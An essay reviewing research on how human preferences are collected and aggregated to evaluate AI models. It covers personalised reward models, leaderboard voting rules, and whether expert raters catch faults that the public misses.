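If private taste is strong, a model trained on one person's ratings should predict or please that person better than a model trained on everyone's. Much of the research on chatbots uses PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies to prompts they had written themselves. *PEARL* reports that people's average ratings of the same model typically differed by more than 13 points out of 100. That figure also reflects differences in the prompts and in how generously people rate, so it is weak evidence of how differently they would rate the same reply.

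A few ratings per person are not enough to train a useful predictor from scratch. *EXACT* (2026) trained a reward model for each person on about 20 comparisons, in a test with ten PRISM participants at a time. Accuracy was 55, 59 and 50 per cent with three different underlying language models, and guessing would give 50. Scores on some other personalisation tests do not apply to ordinary votes. For example, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) draws on PRISM and Arena but keeps only the pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed.

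Images suit this question better because many people can rate the same one. Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI images, with 15 people rating each image. Their predictor combines what people in general like with a person's age, gender and other details, and with the ratings of people whose taste is most similar. For new users who had supplied only a small sample of ratings, it picked the image they preferred in 66.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 64.3 per cent for the best general-purpose model. Personalisation does not explain all of this two-point gap, because only their predictor was trained on ratings from the same collection.

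A stricter test compares images made for one person with images made for another, since the method and the data then improve both equally. In Maerten and colleagues' user study, people preferred the images optimised for them.

The best evidence on chatbots comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a small Llama model from Meta. The second was the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had also learned a separate adjustment for each participant. The fourth was a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

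| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on pooled and personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training therefore provided about three-quarters of the improvement. The personal adjustment added 1.46 points. When people ranked the models after longer conversations, its lead in first-place rankings was too small to distinguish from chance. Using the written description was worse than using none, largely because it led to shorter replies and people tended to choose longer ones.

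This result counts against the strong version of Branwen's argument, that pooled ratings teach a model almost nothing about what individuals want. It does not show that private taste is weak, because the personal adjustment was based on a small model and about 46 old ratings per person. A better method might gain much more. The participants were also inconsistent. After each set of conversations, they rated and ranked the four models, and their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, given each participant's profile and the four conversations, identified the favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

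### Tests with a single judge

A test can rely on one person's taste instead of predicting it. The programmer Simon Willison asks new language models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. They have to write the drawing as SVG, a text format that describes shapes, and he publishes the results on his blog.

When one person judges every drawing, personal taste can't explain a change in the verdicts unless that taste has itself changed. If Willison likes the pelicans of 2026 better than those of 2024, either the drawings have changed or he has. Comparing old and new drawings side by side, in random order and without names, would rule out most of the drift in his standards. Repeating some comparisons would show how consistent he is, which is worth checking even if he is confident in his judgments. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026)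 found that people's ratings of images changed over time by more than the error of an AI system that predicted them.

One prompt is still a narrow test. A model may draw a good pelican on one attempt and a poor one on the next, so comparing one drawing from each can rank two models wrongly. Since the test is well known, a developer could also train a model to draw pelicans on bicycles without improving its other drawings. Willison could reduce both problems by asking each model for several drawings and adding animals and vehicles he has not announced.

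Whether other people would agree with the judge depends on the drawings. Early attempts often had wheels that did not touch the frame or a bird that was hard to recognise, and most people would reject those. Between two competent drawings, private taste matters more. If the variances were the same as in Leder and colleagues' study of abstract art, a second person would share the judge's lasting preference in only about 58 per cent of pairs. With the variances for faces in Hönekopp's first experiment, the figure would be 67 per cent. Judges may not notice that their taste differs from other people's, because people who try to predict someone else's ratings tend to err towards their own, as *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* also found.

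This limitation hardly matters to someone choosing a tool for their own use, because the result doesn't have to apply to anyone else. For example, a woman who wants an assistant for her letters can give two models the same requests, hide their names and pick the letter she would rather send from each pair. If she would choose one model's letters 70 per cent of the time, about 65 pairs are enough to detect that preference reliably.

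## What does one ranking hide when people want different things?

Someone choosing an assistant to help with her own letters can follow her own taste, but a leaderboard has to combine the judgements of people who disagree, as an election does. Two ways of counting the same judgements can produce different winners. Social choice theory is the study of these methods.

### When the average contradicts the majority

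Suppose three people rate two stories, X and Y, from 1 to 5. Two of them give X a 4 and Y a 3, and the third gives X a 1 and Y a 5. Most of them prefer X, but Y has the higher average, 3.7 to 3.0.

Y may deserve to win if the third person really cares more. But perhaps that person just uses extreme marks more freely, in which case Y wins only because of a marking habit. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) draws on earlier work in economics to give a condition under which such averages are meaningful. All raters must agree on which outputs are the best and worst possible, and on what mark each of those two should get. Raters of translations might manage this if they see a correct and an incorrect version of each sentence, but raters of stories cannot, because stories can be excellent in too many ways.

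Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that averaging can reverse a single rater's preference, because whole-number scales force people to round. Suppose a reader's enjoyment runs from 0 to 5 and she always rounds up. She values two stories by system X at 2.9 each, and two by system Y at 2.1 and 3.1. On average she enjoys X's stories more, by 2.9 to 2.6. After rounding, X has two 3s while Y has a 3 and a 4, so Y wins by 3.5 to 3.0. Rounding can shift the gap between two averages by at most one point, so it can reorder only systems of similar quality, such as a new version and its predecessor.

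In an experiment by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 90 people read stories by four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and by human writers. Based on earlier research, the researchers expected five results, including a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Average ratings confirmed two of the five. When the same people estimated the chance that one system was the better writer, their answers confirmed all five. The average ratings still favoured the larger model at each step, but two of the gaps were too small to be statistically significant, so the experiment is weaker evidence that averaging can reverse people's preferences than it may seem.

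### Two populations, one set of results

Pairwise votes avoid the problem of marking habits, since each vote counts once however strongly the voter feels. But they can hide who agrees with whom. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary populations that rank six models.

| Population | Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | A B C D E F |
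| Divided | 40% | F E D C B A |
| Mixed | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins each of the fifteen pairs by 60 to 40. A leaderboard that uses only these totals must therefore rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F in both cases, even with more votes.

Now suppose people try only the top three models. In the mixed population, everyone finds their favourite among them. In the divided population, 40 per cent of people would prefer any of the three models they never try to the ones they do.

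A site could distinguish the two populations by recording several votes from each person. Some people in the divided population prefer F to all three of A, B and C, while nobody in the mixed population does.

### A top five for more people

Haghtalab and colleagues want the top of a leaderboard to represent any large group with similar tastes. They call a list of k models locally stable unless more than 1/k of people prefer the same outside model to everything on the list. For a top three, the limit is 33 per cent. In the divided population, 40 per cent prefer F to all of A, B and C, so that list is not stable, but replacing C with F makes it stable. A whole ranking is stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on are all stable.

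Their method builds a list in rounds. It selects a small group of models that suits many of the sampled users, sets those users aside, and selects the next group for the remaining users. A group suits a user if the user's favourite model in it compares well with their favourites in other groups drawn at random. To produce a ranking, the method builds lists of one, two, four, eight and more models, then joins them end to end without repeats.

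The mathematical guarantee is weak. It allows up to about 64/k of users to prefer an excluded model to every model in the top k, which sets no limit for a top ten because the bound exceeds 100%. The case for the method therefore rests on simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took twenty leading models from Arena's 2025 data, along with their Bradley-Terry rankings in the twenty largest categories of prompt. The rankings and category sizes were real, but the researchers simulated the voters by scattering individual rankings around those of the categories.

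The overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for its top four and top five when the simulated voters stayed close to their category's ranking. When voters strayed further from it, only the top five failed, and when they strayed furthest, there were no failures. The new method passed every time.

The failures were probably less serious than the one in the divided population. An older preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came sixth overall but first in two categories that made up 30 per cent of the simulated voters, above the limits of 25 per cent for a top four and 20 per cent for a top five. But Gemini 2.5 Pro itself topped the list, so these voters would have lost little. Local stability gives a slight preference for an excluded model as much weight as a strong one.

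The new method's rankings also depended on how much the voters varied. Grok 3, which ranked third under Bradley-Terry, ranked below eighth in one run where voters varied little and second in one where they varied a lot. The method also needs more comparisons from each voter. In one run, half of the simulated users made at least 24 comparisons, while Arena had fewer than three votes per user in January 2024.

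### What a Bradley-Terry score rewards

Arena fits one score per model even though its voters want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that fitting a single score amounts to using an old voting rule, the Borda count, if there are enough votes and they cover all pairs equally. A model's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against each other model.

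The scores are fitted so that each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all systems face the same opponents equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the system with more actual wins must have the higher score.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people rank three models P, Q, R and the other 40 per cent rank them Q, R, P.

| Model | Votes won against P | Against Q | Against R | Borda count |
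|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| R | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

P beats both of its rivals in direct votes, but Q ranks first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts Q about 53 Arena points ahead of P. That lead implies that Q should win 58 per cent of the votes between the two, but it wins 40 per cent.

Q is a reasonable winner, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40 per cent of people rank P last. R's influence is harder to defend, because R is nobody's favourite but removing it from the leaderboard would put P first. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that even adding a copy of an existing model can change a Bradley-Terry ranking. The Borda count also gives people a reason to vote insincerely. P's supporters could put P first by choosing R over Q whenever they compare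 the two, although Arena makes this difficult by hiding the models' names.

The count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of the total, and each loses one unit of benefit when the chatbot includes the information, while each of the other 20 per cent gains ten. Including it would raise the average benefit by 1.2 units per student, but students would vote against it by 80 to 20.

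Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to rank options by average benefit. The fitted scores do rank them correctly if people's disagreements are random and equally large for every option.

### The benefit lost by pooling

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much benefit a method can lose in this way. A method's distortion is the average benefit of the best option divided by the average benefit of the option the method chooses, in the worst case. They assume that each person values every option between 0 and 1 and votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number β sets how reliably people vote for the option they value more. If β is 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 votes for the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

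Consider a population with that β. One person in five values answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and the other answers at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for A, and the majority, which has only a slight preference, votes for A 38 per cent of the time. A's total is then

0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8% ≈ 50%

Every pair of answers is tied, so the votes give no reason to choose A. Yet A's average benefit is 0.20, 2.5 times the 0.08 for any other answer.

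Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person votes once and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 2.53 when β is 5. For the top option in a Bradley-Terry ranking, they prove only that the distortion is no more than the square of this number, or 6.4. The best possible guarantee comes from a method called a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities such that no rival would win more than half the votes against the pick on average.

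These figures are worst cases, not estimates of what Arena's users lose. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss for 3,369 people who had each rated four coffees. They turned each training participant's ratings into one simulated vote, used several methods to learn from the votes which coffees to serve, and scored the results with other people's ratings. Compared with serving coffees at random, learning from everyone's votes together raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed mix of coffees would have scored 28 per cent higher than the pooled choice. That gap was 12 per cent with random serving and 8 per cent with a method that used people's group memberships. The researchers had deliberately included groups with unusual tastes, so a typical group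 would lose less. They also treated ratings as benefits, so the problem of marking habits applies here too.

A maximal lottery can neglect minorities too. Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena's votes into four groups by prompt language. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they instead maximised the lowest win rate among the four groups, the weight was spread across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

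### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking is easy to read and more precise than separate rankings for each topic. Dividing a site's votes equally among fifty topics would make the margins of error within each topic about seven times as wide. A single ranking is also a fair guide to most topics. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted about 136,000 Arena votes from 2025 into 53 topics and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one. The lowest correlations were 0.60 for data processing, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.76 for simple factual questions, and the highest were above 0.93.

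Pooling can be a deliberate choice. The main score in Prolific's HUMAINE study is a Borda count, the expected number of points a model would earn by playing every other model once. Petrova and colleagues weighted it to match British and American census data, so a group's influence depends on its share of the population rather than on how many of its members took part. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear winner, despite the differences between demographic groups.

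Some of the evidence against a single ranking is weaker than it looks. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* reports that 72 per cent of decisive votes on Arena cancel out against opposite votes on the same two models. An average split of 64 to 36 would produce this figure whether the voters belong to opposed camps or are all slightly undecided. The paper also reports that five rankings "cover" 96 per cent of votes, compared with 21 per cent for one. But a confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, because a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the set predicts it well.

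The same paper found that Grok 4, among the top five overall, ranked last of 52 models among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The paper's rankings for separate languages were far more decisive than its overall ranking. Rankings for random groups of votes were not far more decisive, so language probably matters. However, the paper judged each ranking by the same votes that had produced it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. With so few votes, a ranking can fit those votes closely and still predict new ones badly.

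*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The team trained a language model to read a prompt and estimate a Bradley-Terry score for every chatbot on that prompt. They then built a router, a program that uses these scores to send each prompt to a suitable chatbot, and it took first place on Arena in January 2025. Since Arena's visitors keep writing new prompts, this suggests that the way chatbots compare really does vary from prompt to prompt, and that the variation is predictable. The method still gives two people with different tastes the same ranking if they type the same prompt.

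A few of the differences between topics are also too large to be chance. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall in the data Jung and colleagues studied but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. About 30 per cent of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so the overall order partly reflects what Arena's visitors ask about. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight topics, so a school could leave out programming and give more weight to history.

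### What counts as an improvement?

To tell whether a new version is better, a developer has to choose how to count people's ratings. Suppose five people give an old version and two possible updates each a score out of ten, and all use the scale in the same way.

| Version | The five ratings | Votes against the old version | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | – | 6.0 | 6 |
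| Smoother | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 4 to 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Bolder | 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 2 to 3 | 7.0 | 5 |

The smoother version wins the vote, but the bolder one has a higher average. A developer who cares most about the worst-served user would release neither.

Direct votes and leaderboard scores can also conflict. Suppose, in the example of P, Q and R, that Q's developer changes its style. A third of P's supporters now like Q best, but the 40 per cent who used to rank Q first now rank R first, Q second and P still last. Q's share of the votes against P rises from 40 to 60 per cent, so it now beats both rivals. Its share against R falls from 100 to 60 per cent, so its Borda count falls from 70 to 60. On a Bradley-Terry leaderboard, Q's lead over P shrinks from 53 points to 47, even though Q now beats P in direct votes.

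## Do expert raters see what the public misses?

Votes cannot reveal a fault that the voters did not notice, however they are counted. If a translation leaves out half a sentence and the voters cannot read the original, the omission does not lower its score. When experts vote differently from the public, they may have caught such faults or may just have different tastes, and the votes alone do not show which. Machine translation has the longest record of what happens when experts replace the public.

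### Translators and the claim of parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and their scores for the human and machine versions did not differ significantly.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to pick the better of two English translations. Some saw the Chinese original and judged accuracy, while others saw only the same two translations and judged which was better English. The table leaves out ties.

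| What they judged | What they read | Votes for the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| English | Single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) |
| English | Whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) |

Professionals rated the human translation as more accurate only when they could read the whole article. When they read single sentences, they, like the crowd, found no significant difference. In one article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Raters who see one sentence at a time cannot notice that the name keeps changing.

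The 178 votes on accuracy came from four translators judging the same fifty articles, so the result is less certain than it would be with 178 independent votes. The translators also agreed only modestly, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32 across the experiment.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, separated the effect of expertise from that of the rating method. Crowd workers and professionals rated translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, on the same scale from 0 to 6. Both groups could see the surrounding text. Other professionals marked every error, with 1 point for most minor errors, 5 for a major one and 25 for a hopelessly garbled passage. These are some of the average scores for English to German.

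| Translation | Crowd (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Second human | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers' scores all lie within half a point of each other, while the professionals' scores cover a range four times as wide. The crowd workers also rated the best machine's translations above the paraphrase, which linguists had made by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

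For Chinese to English, crowd raters scored a machine translation highest, and the competition's official ratings placed a human translation last of nine. Professionals ranked the two human translations highest, whether they scored translations on the scale or marked errors. Most of the automatic metrics that Freitag and colleagues tested matched the professionals' error-based ranking better than the competition's human ratings did.

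Marking errors also makes raters justify their scores. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese among Freitag's raters who marked errors, significantly better than for ratings on a scale.

Machines have since closed much of the gap. WMT (2025) described general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, though translation in science, finance and law was far from solved. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the competition had by then moved to harder material and mostly had professionals mark errors in texts of several paragraphs. In November 2026, *REBEAL* (2026) concluded from WMT's error-marking data that the human reference translations were no longer the best. However, a reference is one translator's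 commissioned work, so beating it does not mean beating the best human translators.

Crowd raters who already saw no difference in 2018 could not have detected later progress. Professional raters may also be approaching a limit. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement among human annotators, and on some tasks an LLM agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

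### Trained writers and general readers

A story, unlike a translation, has no original to check it against. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers, mostly from leading American creative writing programmes, competed with AI models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts without knowing which came from AI. No writer judged their own work.

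The researchers first gave the models only instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The figures for models without fine-tuning are approximate conversions of the published odds ratios.

| What they judged | AI model | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
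| Writing quality | Instructions only | 26% | 57% |
| Writing quality | Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Match to the author's style | Instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Match to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, general readers preferred the AI's writing to that of trained writers, while trained writers preferred the human writing. A company testing its model would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which group it relied on. Fine-tuning improved the AI's results with both groups, but only the trained writers switched from clearly preferring the human writing to preferring the AI's.

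The trained writers were responding to something real in the text. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts made from instructions alone, and the more confidently it flagged an excerpt, the less the trained writers liked it. General readers' ratings hardly varied with the program's confidence. The program flagged only 3 per cent of the excerpts from fine-tuned models. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of the link between detection and the trained writers' dislike before fine-tuning, and almost none afterwards.

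Experts may notice a cliché, but that doesn't show that it makes a story worse for someone who doesn't mind it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the reasons that trained writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Both sets of reasons describe real features of the text, but the two groups weigh them differently.

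The trained writers agreed with each other much more than general readers did, with a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 before the AI was fine-tuned, compared with 0.08. That could mean they saw the same merits, or that similar programmes had taught them to like the same things. They had also written the human excerpts, so a shared style might have led them to favour those excerpts. Loyalty to human authors cannot fully explain their preferences, because the same writers chose the fine-tuned AI's writing when they did not know an AI had written it.

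Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of the writers that they had preferred AI text. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing, and some began to define good writing by the process and intention behind it. A panel that adopted that definition would be judging who wrote a text, which nobody can tell from the text alone.

These excerpts were short, and the human writers were imitating someone else's style. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI can sustain a novel, just as ratings of single sentences were weak evidence about whole articles.

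### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Two unrelated datasets from 2026 are called TASTE. Research TASTE, from August, covers proposals for AI safety research, and Design TASTE, from May, covers graphic design.

*TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* describes how Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built Research TASTE for Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three proposals for each of 45 research questions, 135 in all. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, four to each question. Each scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

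The researchers in the other pair had not heard the discussion, so their scores provided an independent check. The first five rows of the table compare proposals that answered the same question.

| Verdicts | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
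| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 |

Experienced researchers judging alone agreed barely more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only among verdicts given with strong confidence, from 59 to 68 per cent, but there were so few comparisons that the difference could easily be chance. Averaging partners' scores without discussion gave 57 per cent, which is weak evidence that discussion adds something.

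Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. Some pairs contained proposals that answered different questions, and no proposal appeared more than ten times. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in 77 per cent of the 85 pairs where those scores were not tied. When the proposals answered different questions, this comparison often combined scores from two researchers, and differences in how they used the scale may have lowered agreement slightly.

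Nineteen AI models then predicted the labels. Their accuracy ranged from 41 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

### How much can 92 pairs show?

A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. About 95 per cent of such models would score between about 40 and 60 per cent, and all the results fall within that range. If all nineteen models had guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one scored as well as Fable 5. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was not guessing.

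The human figure has a 95 per cent range of about 68 to 86 per cent, so people appear better than the models at predicting these labels. But the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and four of those appear ten times each. In the 52 pairs without those four, human agreement falls to about 70 per cent and Fable 5 scores 62 per cent. The 8-point difference is smaller than its random error.

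One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and two supplied 65 between them, so a model could do well by learning two people's preferences. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' verdicts, the models often learned crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### Does filtering find the truth or keep the easy cases?

Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so there was no outcome to compare the labels with. The researchers' discussions give some idea of what filtering might remove. Baig and colleagues had an LLM sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 32 per cent, someone had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one had not known about earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes, and a verdict without them is probably closer to the truth.

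Another 44 per cent came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, or from different views on how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility. Careful people can still disagree about these after a long discussion. Filtering for strong confidence and large score gaps removes many of these cases but doesn't resolve the disagreements.

For verdicts given before the discussions, agreement was only 46 to 53 per cent, even when scores were at least two points apart. It reached 83 per cent only when researchers were also strongly confident after the discussions, and that figure is based on 18 comparisons.

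Selection may have inflated the final 77 per cent too. Baig and colleagues chose their filters partly by checking which ones raised agreement, then measured agreement on the same data. They also collected proposals for 24 more questions from only four of the researchers, using a slightly different method. Agreement on these proposals was much lower, which they took as a sign of poorer data, and they left them out. A new set of proposals, with the filters fixed in advance, would give a fairer estimate.

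The surviving pairs are easy in the sense that another researcher from a similar background would probably give the same answer, but they were hard for the models. Even on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers supported the label, Fable 5 was right only 64 per cent of the time. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model has learned the judgements these researchers share, but it cannot test judgement on the disputed proposals, some of which may be the most valuable.

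Baig and colleagues also compared AI proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but this is weak evidence that AI matches human researchers. The raters agreed with each other only about half the time, so they would probably have produced the same result even if one side had been much better.

### Designers agree about as much as diners

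For Design TASTE, Zhu and colleagues recruited two panels of five professional designers and divided nine criteria between them. Each panel compared images from four AI models on 80 prompts. One judged criteria such as mood, colour harmony and visual hierarchy, while the other judged how well the images followed a written description, for instance whether they included the requested text and colours.

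On average, two designers chose the same image in about 58 per cent of pairs. Using the same method on other data, Zhu and colleagues found agreement equivalent to 57 per cent for people ranking sushi, 61 per cent for films and 65 per cent for photo-style AI images. Designers agreed least about colour harmony (55 per cent) and most about whether the requested text was correct (61 per cent). Spotting a misspelt word takes little design training, so expertise may not explain the higher agreement on text.

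The five designers split three to two on 47 per cent of pairs and were unanimous on 17 per cent. Coin tosses would have given 62.5 and about 6 per cent. The designers clearly shared some taste, but a different panel could easily reverse many of the close results.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the designers had a weak common taste and were not split into rival camps. They looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers image A to B, B to C and C to A, and found no more than chance would produce. But this result does not rule out camps. If three designers share one ranking and two have the exact reverse, the three win every vote and there is never a cycle.

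Nine automatic judges, six of them general models that can read images and three of them programs built to score images, matched the panel's majority in 50 to 54 per cent of pairs. The model trained on the designers' choices did better, at 61 per cent. The "single-rater ceiling" of 74 per cent is too high a benchmark for this model because it includes each designer's own vote in the majority. Designers choosing at random would score 69 per cent by that method. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting a two–two tie as half right, gives about 60 per cent. The trained model therefore predicted the panel's majority roughly as well as a designer did, and the ready-made judges did worse.

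Neither Research TASTE nor Design TASTE included a lay panel. Without one, they cannot show that experts noticed anything the public would have missed.

### Are Arena's voters wrong half the time?

Surge AI, a company that sells expert ratings to AI developers, has published an undated attack on Arena. The company claims that visitors skim answers for two seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them.

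In one of its examples, which is hard to dispute, a visitor preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake tin is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round tin's area is about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one's is 117. In another case, the winning answer was wrong about when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*.

Two examples cannot support a figure for 500 votes, and Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, what criteria the reviewers used or whether they already knew how the visitor had voted. It also does not say how it counted ties. If every verdict was a choice between two answers, random votes would produce 50 per cent disagreement, so Surge AI's 52 per cent would mean that Arena's votes are no better than chance. If "tie" and "both are bad" counted as separate verdicts, the figure would be much less damning. People choosing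 among four labels in SocialArena disagreed with each other about 43 per cent of the time.

The most important missing number is how often Surge AI's reviewers disagreed with each other. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 52 per cent reflects careless voting and how much reflects ordinary differences of opinion. The company also has a commercial interest in concluding that public votes are useless, which is a good reason to want to see the method and the data, though it doesn't make the conclusion false.

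Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS, who founded Arena, had reached a much more favourable conclusion about visitors' votes in 2024. They randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students rejudged the battles without knowing which model wrote which answer, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with these experts in 73 to 83 per cent of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79 to 90 per cent. LMSYS attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

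The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4-Turbo was much the better model and the experts preferred it in 83 to 89 per cent of battles. If each verdict is treated as a choice between two answers, someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with the experts more often than the real visitors did.

In the check, visitors and experts ranked the models in the same order but differed on how far apart the models were. GPT-4-Turbo won 81 per cent of visitors' votes against Llama-2-13B, which corresponds to a lead of about 250 Arena points, and 87 to 89 per cent of experts' votes, which corresponds to 330 to 370 points. Random clicking in one vote out of five would be enough to lower 89 per cent to 81.

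Surge AI may therefore be right that many individual votes are careless, while Arena is right that the public can rank models of very different quality. Random carelessness shrinks the gaps between models, and a site can make up for it by collecting more votes. But if most visitors miss the same kind of error, more votes only make the wrong result more precise. LMSYS tested unevenly matched models, where missing such errors was unlikely to change the winner, but it could change the winner between two leading models a few points apart.

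### When does expertise raise the ceiling?

Professional translators saw important differences between systems that looked almost equal to crowd raters, so their ratings could measure a wider range of quality. But professionals who saw only single sentences missed accuracy errors that became visible in whole articles. Similarly, a physicist who skims two research plans may judge them no better than an attentive layperson with time to look things up.

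Agreement among experts is useful evidence, but it can come from shared training as well as shared perception. Low agreement doesn't prove that expertise is useless, because experts may each catch different faults. The evidence is stronger when an expert points out a fault and other people then agree that it is one. A visitor who learns the areas of the two cake tins will probably want to change their vote, but a reader may go on liking a sentence after learning that trained writers find it clichéd.

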